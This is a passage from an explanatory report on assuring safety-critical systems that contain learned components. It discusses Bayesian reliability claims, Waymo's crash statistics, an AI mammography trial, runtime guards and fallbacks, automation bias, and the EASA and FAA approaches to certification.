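Conservative Bayesian methods require much less from the assessor. She states one or two beliefs that she can defend, and the method assumes the rest is as unfavourable to the system as those beliefs allow. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed one such method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to driverless cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*.

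Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that a driverless car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, h. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly a tenth of h if she is right and just above h if she is wrong. Her odds that the car is safer than people start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death they become:

9 × e^(0.9hn)

The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If she had initially been only 50 per cent sure, she would need about 300 million, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The saving therefore comes entirely from the strength of the earlier evidence. If that evidence is poor, the answer will be poor too, even if the derivation looks sound.

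The method is most powerful where software might have no dangerous faults at all. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that an autopilot has none, and the fleet then completes its first year without a failure. Even on the least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent, the chance of ten more clean years is about 93 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives 9 per cent, so the higher figure comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial belief.

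This approach mostly doesn't work for learned components, because nobody can plausibly be 90 per cent sure that an image classifier never makes a mistake. An assessor might still be that sure about a whole car, which has other sensors and can slow down when its perception is uncertain, but she would need to explain the basis for her belief.

### The record of driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This record is by far the best evidence about any safety-critical system that relies on learned components.

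Waymo takes its crash data from reports that US law requires it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. The company leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was to blame, and injuries to people both inside and outside the Waymo.

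| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169. A carefully driven car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious recent crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

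The methods have been peer reviewed. The most recent of the main journal papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. However, Waymo supplies the mileage data and publishes the findings as part of its own safety research.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study led by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police, whereas Waymo had to report even scrapes. To allow for this, the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and considered whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They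 judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes might meet that test. On that count, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

The two studies agree on injuries but use very different baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report, and compares its cars with human driving in the dense districts they serve. Teoh and colleagues make no such allowance and use the whole urban area. Both approaches are defensible, so the human benchmark depends partly on researchers' choices. A rough and deliberately harsh test is to compare Waymo's own count for its cars in the city, 0.67 injury crashes per million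 miles, with the lower human figure. The rate for Waymo's cars is still 47 per cent lower.

Empty cars are a more awkward problem. Waymos often drive with nobody inside, between passengers or on the way to a charger, so there are fewer people to injure if they crash. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 cars. Jang (2026) studied crashes of driverless cars from several companies in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. The estimate does not cover differences in the number of crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82 per cent. This is a good reply because it suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the improvement.

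Many people drive old cars with fewer safety features, which also makes Waymo look slightly better in comparisons with the average driver. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent below those of recent models. No such comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because their crash rate cannot be calculated without knowing how far they drive. Waymo does compare its software with an ideal attentive driver in simulated conflicts.

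Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary streets in these cities. The evidence does not cover motorways, snow or Waymo's competitors, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues add that outperforming human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

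The figure for serious injuries rests on very few crashes. The published numbers imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the true average were as high as nine, chance alone could produce three, so the real reduction might be nearer 85 per cent than 95. Waymo also counts a serious-injury crash only once there is a police report, so a few late reports could change the figure noticeably.

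Fatal crash rates are even harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but this is weak evidence of safety. The human drivers in their comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three.

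Waymo's total has since passed 224 million miles, the distance that the zero-failure calculation gives for the 2022 death rate, but the cars have not passed the test because their record is no longer free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human figures also include blameless drivers.

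At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. By a common test, the difference would be statistically significant if Waymo had been in one fatal crash over that distance, but not if it had been in two. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. At its present rate of growth, it should reach the necessary distance fairly soon.

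All of this evidence came after the cars were on the road. In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles there with no one at the wheel, far too few to estimate the rate of serious injuries. The decision to begin had to be based on simulation, supervised driving and engineering argument.

### What a clinical trial can settle

In medicine, unlike in aviation, researchers can run a randomised trial to compare outcomes with and without the system before hospitals adopt it widely, if the harm is common enough.

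The largest trial of this kind for AI took place in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, an AI program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

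The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a rate 12 per cent lower. The trial was designed to test whether AI makes the rate more than 20 per cent worse. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, which ruled that out but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists with AI also detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

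Randomisation removes most of the disputes about baselines that arise with driverless cars. Nobody had to estimate how many cancers an average radiologist would have missed in these women, because the second group provided a direct comparison. The trial also measured the combined effect of the program and the radiologists who used it. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years, and results might differ with another program or in a country with different screening practices.

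The trial was possible because interval cancers are not very rare. About one woman in 600 had one, so the researchers found 175 cases in two years of follow-up. A trial to show that an autopilot causes fewer than one crash in a billion hours would have no crashes to count.

The extubation predictor is much closer to the mammography program than to the autopilot, because failed extubations are common enough for a trial to measure their rate. A trial would need about 1,400 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 15 to 10 per cent, or more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients. Chen and colleagues had the records of more than three times as many patients from a single hospital.

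## Can the system be made safe without assuring the learned component?

Testing can show that a learned component fails less than once in a thousand uses, perhaps less than once in ten thousand, but not less than once in a billion. One response is to design the rest of the system so that the component does not have to be that reliable. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) call this the "safe use of AI", as distinct from "safe AI", and think researchers have concentrated too much on making the AI itself safe.

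They argue that assurance requires people to predict what a component will do, so developers who want to assure an AI must choose a simpler kind or restrict what it can learn, either of which loses some of the benefit. They also point out that designers often want AI for reasons other than safety. For example, a learned program might make a car's cruise control smoother, while a separate function with simple rules uses radar or laser measurements to brake before a collision. If the learned program does something odd, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but rarely a danger.

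In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further. They want researchers to stop trying to "align" AI models, which means training them to behave as people intend, because they consider alignment intractable for systems nobody can read. They would treat every learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check what it does.

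### Guards, safe regions and fallbacks

A guard is a separate part that checks a component's output or the system's state during operation and steps in when either passes a limit. It helps most where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest defining a "viability domain", a region of operation in which the system stays safe, and using the guard to keep the system inside it. The guard for a nuclear reactor needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed model of the core.

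Engineers often use a Simplex architecture to keep a system safe without assuring its learned component. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple verified controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor switches between them. The fallback can be much less capable than the main controller because it only has to keep the system safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

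Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the example of a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary set by map coordinates. Suppose a learned controller flies a drone over a farm to inspect crops, and a busy road runs along one edge. The following figures are invented. The guard has its own satellite receiver, and up to half a second passes between a position reading and the moment the drone starts to slow. The fallback controller slows the drone at 3 metres per second squared and then makes it hover. From 15 metres per second, the drone needs:

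15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 45 metres

If the position reading can be wrong by 5 metres, it seems that the guard should take over 50 metres from the fence. But this calculation assumes that the drone keeps a steady speed during the half-second delay, and nobody has shown that the learned controller will do that. At worst, it might accelerate towards the road at 3 metres per second squared, so that the drone is doing 16.5 metres per second when the fallback takes over:

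15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 16.5² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 53 metres

The guard must therefore act at about 58 metres from the fence. If it acted only at 50 metres, the drone could cross the fence by 8 metres. At 5 metres per second, the same formula gives a limit of about 15 metres, so the learned controller can still inspect plants fairly near the edge by flying slowly.

### What must be proved about the guard

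With the right limit, engineers can leave the learned controller out of the argument that the drone stays inside the fence. They have to prove three other things, which Winther and Fredriksen set out for any system of this kind:

- The monitor detects that the system is leaving its bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The fallback can keep the system safe from whatever state it is in at the handover.
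- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the fallback from working.

For the drone, the first claim depends on the position error and the delay staying within the stated figures. The second depends on the drone slowing as fast as assumed, even with a strong wind behind it and a nearly flat battery. For the third, engineers might put the fallback on its own computer, so that a crash in the learned controller's software cannot freeze the fallback too. These are ordinary engineering claims about a short program and some hardware. Someone must also show that the fence is the right limit, because this guard will not stop the drone from hitting a farm worker inside the fence.

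Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a guarantee holds whatever the learned component does, even if somebody replaces it during operation. Every command must pass through the guard, and the guard must work out the whole set of safe commands without relying on information from the component. They warn against a common shortcut, in which the guard tests each proposed command separately. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands, and a learned planner keeps making new proposals until one passes. If ten unsafe proposals arrive and the test's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

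1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

After fifty proposals the chance is 92 per cent. This can happen even if the planner is not hostile, because many planners normally try again after a rejection.

A guard also reduces performance somewhat. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) explains that the unverified controller can operate freely only within the region where engineers have certified the fallback. If they can certify only gentle braking for the drone, the guard must act further from the fence. The paper's method enlarges the region for mobile robots by recalculating it for current conditions and switching between several fallbacks. In tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

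### A separate safety system

Winther and Fredriksen prefer a design with a further layer, a protection system independent of all the controls. In a chemical plant, this might be a trip that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high. An owner who installs a learned controller would keep the old controls as a fallback to stop the AI from setting off the trip too often. Winther and Fredriksen describe the AI in this design as primarily a reliability problem.

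That understates the effect on safety a little. HSE guidance on control systems warns that poor controls can make an accident more likely by calling on the protection system more often. Suppose the trip fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and the old controls let the pressure rise too far once in ten years. The chance of an accident is then:

0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000 a year

If the learned controller lets the pressure rise once a year, the chance of an accident becomes 1 in 1,000 a year, even though the trip is unchanged. Someone still has to measure how often the controller lets the pressure rise, but testing can readily measure a rate of once a year, which it can't do for a rate of once in a billion hours.

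Defence in depth means using several different protections so that one failure does not cause an accident. HSE's guidance mentions relief valves, which release pressure mechanically, and bunds, which are walls that hold back a spill even if software fails. It favours simple measures over complex ones.

### Two channels and the trouble with multiplying

Where no simple guard exists, designers may add a second learned component and have the system act if either detects a danger. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in:

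10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million encounters

But some people are harder to detect than others. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the example of a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain, and argue that a single average failure rate hides such differences. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 takes place in heavy rain at night, that each detector misses 1 person in 100 in those conditions, and that neither misses anyone otherwise. Each detector still has the same average, one miss in 10,000. Both now miss the same person in:

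0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million encounters

That is a hundred times as often as simple multiplication suggests, even though the misses on any given rainy night are independent. Shared training data can be a bigger problem. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and both detectors' training pictures include no wheelchairs, both may miss these pedestrians every time, in which case the second detector gives them no added protection.

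The general rule is:

P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to do badly in the same situations, and negative if A does well where B does badly. Designers who want diversity try to make it as low as possible, for example by pairing a camera with radar, which works in the dark. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance for the car industry, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov also identify the correlation between failures as the key factor. They cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems that were too similar to the primary ones failed in the same way. Designers can lower the correlation, but showing that it is low enough takes the same lengthy joint testing as for separately written programs.

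A simple guard partly avoids this problem. Rushby's idea that software might be perfect is implausible for an image classifier but reasonable for a few lines that calculate a stopping distance. A perfect guard program does not fail in easy or hard situations, so it cannot share the learned component's weaknesses. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the guard's software has no dangerous fault, and the learned controller heads for the road on one flight in 1,000, then:

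P(drone crosses the fence) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 flights

This covers only the software. The guard's satellite receiver can still fail, and hills or jamming could affect both it and the learned controller's receiver at the same time.

### When the guard has to see

The drone's guard is simple because a satellite receiver gives it the one fact it needs. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs to know where the pedestrians are, and finding them is the task designers wanted a learned component for. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception is difficult to provide without AI, so the guard may need AI as well. Engineers would then again have two learned channels whose failures may coincide.

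Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any guard that cannot measure everything relevant. Take two situations that call for different actions, such as an empty road and a road with someone in dark clothes on it. Let a be the chance that the guard allows an unsafe action, b the chance that it blocks a safe and useful one, and d a measure of how far the guard's readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the readings always tell them apart. Then:

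a + b + d ≥ 1

If d is 0.3 and the guard blocks no more than 10 per cent of safe actions, it will allow at least 60 per cent of unsafe ones. To get both error rates down to 1 in 10,000, the designers need sensors that make d at least 0.9998, however well they program the guard.

One of the proponents' answers is that a guard can work with less information than the main system. It need not tell a pedestrian from a bicycle if it can detect that something solid is in the way, and lasers and radar measure distance directly. A guard that ignored categories might have stopped Uber's car in Tempe. But it may also brake for steam or a plastic bag, and false alarms of this kind led Uber to delay braking.

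Bloomfield and Rushby would also accept AI-based checkers if they are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but they do not explain how to demonstrate this for perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they suggest a different approach, called predictive processing, for building a model of the surroundings that engineers can assure. The system keeps a model of the world, uses it to predict what the sensors will report next, and treats a mismatch as a sign of error. A person walking steadily across a road would remain one object in such a model, however the classifier labelled her. The idea is promising, but they present it only as a possibility.

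Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if designers use it for a safety function and cannot assure it.

A guard also needs something safe to do when it takes over. A drone can hover and a reactor can shut down, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air and a ventilator must not stop at all. Even a car that stops can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss driverless taxis that got in the way of emergency crews, and an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 in which a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, and the car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a crash, dragging her about 6 metres. This fallback was safe only if nobody was under the car. Winther and Fredriksen add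 that some processes change too fast for any handover to work.

### People as the safeguard

The extubation predictor controls no machine, so there is no fallback controller to switch to. Its safeguard is the doctor who reads the estimate and decides whether to extubate. She usually sees the program's answer before settling on her own, so she may repeat its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. This possibility makes it harder to count her as an independent second channel in a safety case.

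The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study using short primary care cases, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations than in the correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

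Other studies found much less of this. The same paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI's advice overall and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is reassuring about specialists with time to think, but less so about a tired junior doctor on a night shift.

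Designers might have the program withhold its estimate when the estimate is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led the clinicians to miss more cases, perhaps because some of them took a withheld estimate as a sign that nothing was wrong.

People may also lose the skill they need to catch the program's errors. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that they compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI that points out growths. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these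 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was not randomised, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the doctors' workload had also changed. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which might itself explain the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

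| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors could still have become modestly worse, since the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Norwegian study is the better designed of the two. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet established that it happens.

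### How much credit for a person?

Regulators of chemical plants have long had to estimate how reliably people intervene. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an operator responding to an alarm to meet the industry's full standard for safety systems.

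These figures are for someone who responds to an alarm. No alarm sounds when an extubation estimate is wrong, so a tenfold reduction is probably too generous unless the hospital has evidence for it. The hospital could gather that evidence by showing its staff realistic cases that include wrong estimates and counting how many of the wrong estimates they reject. If they accepted half of them, as the nurses did, the safety case could claim only a twofold reduction.

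Past records are a poor substitute for such a test because they cover only patients whose tubes doctors decided to remove. When the Taiwanese model wrongly predicted success, the doctors had presumably expected success too, so the records cannot show how often a doctor would correct the model.

A safety driver in a test car has an even harder job than a plant operator, because she must notice the danger herself and act within seconds. Suppose, generously, that she must intervene only once every 10,000 miles and fails one time in ten. She would then fail to handle ten emergencies per million miles. Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the supervised car would do worse than human drivers if more than about four in ten of those emergencies injured someone.

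As a self-driving car improves, emergencies become rarer, but the safety driver's job becomes harder. At 25 miles an hour, a driver working full time will have to intervene about once every ten weeks if the car needs her every 10,000 miles, and about once every two years if it needs her every 100,000 miles. The company can hardly assume that she will watch the road as closely in the second case. The operator in the Tempe crash was not watching the road closely. A safety case that relies on a driver therefore needs evidence of how attentive drivers are after months without an emergency, and the company has to collect it again whenever the car improves.

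## What evidence is now asked for about the learned component itself?

Guards, separate safety systems and attentive people limit the harm from a learned component's mistakes, but whoever writes the safety case still has to show how often the component makes them. If doctors catch half of an extubation predictor's wrong estimates, the other half can still affect patients. If a car's guard also has to recognise pedestrians, the car's safety depends almost entirely on how good the learned components are.

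EASA calls the work of gathering this evidence "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well on inputs absent from its training data, and cope with noise and unusual conditions.

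### From requirements to data

Developers first derive the component's requirements from those for the whole system. For the extubation predictor, one requirement might be the threshold suggested earlier, that at most 3 per cent of patients with a high estimate need a new tube within 48 hours. Developers also state the operating domain, for example adults in one unit who have passed the breathing test, and what the program must do when a reading is missing.

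A test result within a numerical limit may not be enough to show that a model meets it. In the Taiwanese tests, 27 of about 1,185 patients predicted to succeed failed, or 2.3 per cent. But a model with a true failure rate of 3.1 per cent would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the developers could not claim a rate of 3 per cent or less with 95 per cent confidence.

One requirement for the data is that they be complete, meaning they cover every part of the operating domain. If doctors think that three age bands, five reasons for ventilation, three lengths of stay and the presence or absence of lung disease all matter, there are 90 kinds of patient. The Taiwanese training set had about 3,640 patients, or 40 of each kind on average, of whom only about three would be failures. Some kinds would probably have no failures.

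The data must also be representative, with each kind of case about as common as it will be in use. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that too many samples from one part of the domain will shift a model. The artificial failures that the Taiwanese researchers added to their training data probably had this effect. Completeness and representativeness can conflict, because a developer who collects extra cases of a rare condition makes it look more common than it is. One remedy is to add the rare cases to the training data but keep the test data in natural proportions.

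Finally, the labels must be correct. Somebody has to define a failed extubation and check the labels in a sample of records against that definition. The first Epic sepsis model shows what can happen when the definition is wrong.

### Three sets of data, and what to do with them

Developers divide the data into three sets. The training algorithm uses the training data to set the weights. Developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose one. They keep the test data for a final measurement. (Machine learning researchers use "validation" in this narrower sense, which has little to do with checking that requirements are right.)

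The test data must not be used to choose between versions of a model, because the best score among many versions is partly due to luck. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that are all wrong for 10 per cent of patients, and tests each on the same 400 patients. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically appear to be wrong for only about 7 per cent, although its true error rate is still 10 per cent. The data sets must also share no patients, or the model may score well by recognising people whose data it was trained on.

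EASA wants records that let an engineer trace each version of a model from raw data through training runs to the finished product. These records help an investigator find out which data and settings produced a faulty model, but they do not explain any of the model's weights.

Verification then compares the trained model with its requirements on the test data. A single average can hide a weak spot, so Herd and colleagues divide the operating domain into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. Three yes-or-no factors, such as rain, strong wind and darkness, give eight situations. In the simplest form of their method, the uncertainty after n observations in one situation is:

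2 ÷ (n + 2)

Uncertainty falls from 20 per cent after eight observations to 1 per cent after 198. Applying the method to a program that detects people and vehicles in driving scenes exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. The difficulty is the number of situations, because ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024, many of them too rare to test properly.

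The last step is to show that the model running in the product matches the one the developers tested. They can run the same inputs through both, on the hardware that will be used in service, and compare the outputs. For the extubation predictor, a difference of half a percentage point hardly matters at 80 per cent, but near the cut-off it can change the label from "low chance" to "high chance". So the developers need to count changed labels as well as measure the average difference. If the hardware changes later, EASA expects them to work out which checks to repeat.

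Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from system requirements to detailed design and code, and the right arm goes up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the version that SAE and EUROCAE have drafted, developers go down through component requirements, data and training, and up through verification of the trained model. They then go down again to implement the model in ordinary software and hardware, and up through integration to tests of the whole system.

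The W makes the process look more like conventional development than it is. In a conventional project, a reviewer can read the design at the bottom of the V. At the bottom of the learning V she finds weights, so she cannot work out what the model will do, even with good records of the earlier steps. She therefore has to rely mostly on the test results.

### AMLAS turns the steps into an argument

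Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* in 2021. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages that largely match the steps above. At each stage the developers produce part of a safety argument and the evidence for it. The table applies AMLAS to the extubation predictor, with invented evidence.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
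|---|---|---|
| Scope | The predictor's share of the system's safety requirements is correct | Hazard analysis with doctors and nurses |
| Component requirements | A 3 per cent limit on failures among high estimates is enough to control early removal | Review of outcomes in the unit |
| Data | The records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts for each kind of patient; a check of 300 labels |
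| Learning | The developers chose a suitable kind of model and trained it properly | Comparison of several models on validation data |
| Verification | The model meets the limit on patients it has not met | Results on separate test data |
| Deployment | It still meets the limit on the ward's computers, with the ward's data | Comparison of outputs; a trial without showing doctors the estimates |

Setting out the argument this way helps a reviewer see which claims an objection affects. Suppose she notices that some patients who struggled after extubation received oxygen through a tight-fitting mask and never needed a new tube. The records count them all as successes. If the hospital regards some of those cases as failures, the data claim fails. The claims about learning, verification and deployment then fail too, even if the test results are excellent, because all these claims depend on the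 same labels.

AMLAS leaves developers to argue how much evidence is enough, such as whether a check of 300 labels is sufficient. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, the check will find about six errors, but that error rate may matter a great deal when only 7 per cent of patients fail. The method also inherits the main weakness of safety cases, since nobody has shown that developers who use it produce safer systems.

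### Europe writes the rules first

EASA and the FAA agree on most of the technical problems but have approached them in opposite orders. EASA published an AI roadmap in 2020 and then detailed guidance, so that applicants would know what it expected before it approved anything. The guidance classifies AI systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people under their oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the A to E scale for the severity of a failure.

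For now, EASA does not accept learned components at levels A and B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two further restrictions. Training must finish before the component enters service, and it must be supervised, meaning every training example comes with the right answer. Developers also cannot claim a lower assurance level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. This limits how much they can gain from the protective designs in the previous section.

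The guidance is now becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

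EASA released a third issue of its guidance for comment in June 2026. It extends the framework to Level 3, which covers systems that work with nobody present, and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Europe still has no final rules for systems that only advise a pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's account of its recent work, written for a conference in September 2026, mentions none.

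### The United States starts with applications

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA says it wants to use existing rules wherever they work, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and learn from real projects. An applicant with something new agrees on a method with the FAA in an "issue paper", which applies to one project. General guidance follows once several projects have shown what works. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, and treats systems that keep "learning" in service as a matter for research.

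The FAA expects its general regulations to work for learned components, because they already require an aircraft maker to show that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures are tolerable. The difficulty is with its software guidance. Two research papers examined DO-178C objective by objective to determine how far it could apply to learned components. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concluded that a learned component could satisfy the objectives for Level D. Level D has far fewer objectives than the higher levels and none for structural coverage, so it omits many of the requirements that a neural network cannot meet.

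*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempted to meet DO-178C Level C with a network that reads runway signs. DO-178C calls for "low-level" requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them. A network has none, so the researchers treated the trained network as its own low-level requirements. They then tested it against the higher-level requirements, so they also had to verify that the test cases were correct.

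Using the network as its own specification is ingenious, but partly just relabels the network. Programmers can still check that the aircraft's code reproduces it faithfully. In ordinary software, however, the low-level requirements also let a reviewer see why the design should work in untested cases. The network doesn't provide that explanation, and its mistakes become part of the specification.

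### Should regulators judge the process or the product?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's main complaint about learning assurance is that it focuses on how developers made a model and not enough on the model itself. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six things it wants applicants to define requirements for and measure. This table illustrates them with invented examples for a program that recommends a cruising altitude.

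| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | Recommends the right altitude in 99 of 100 cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain and outside it | Never recommends an altitude the aircraft cannot reach |
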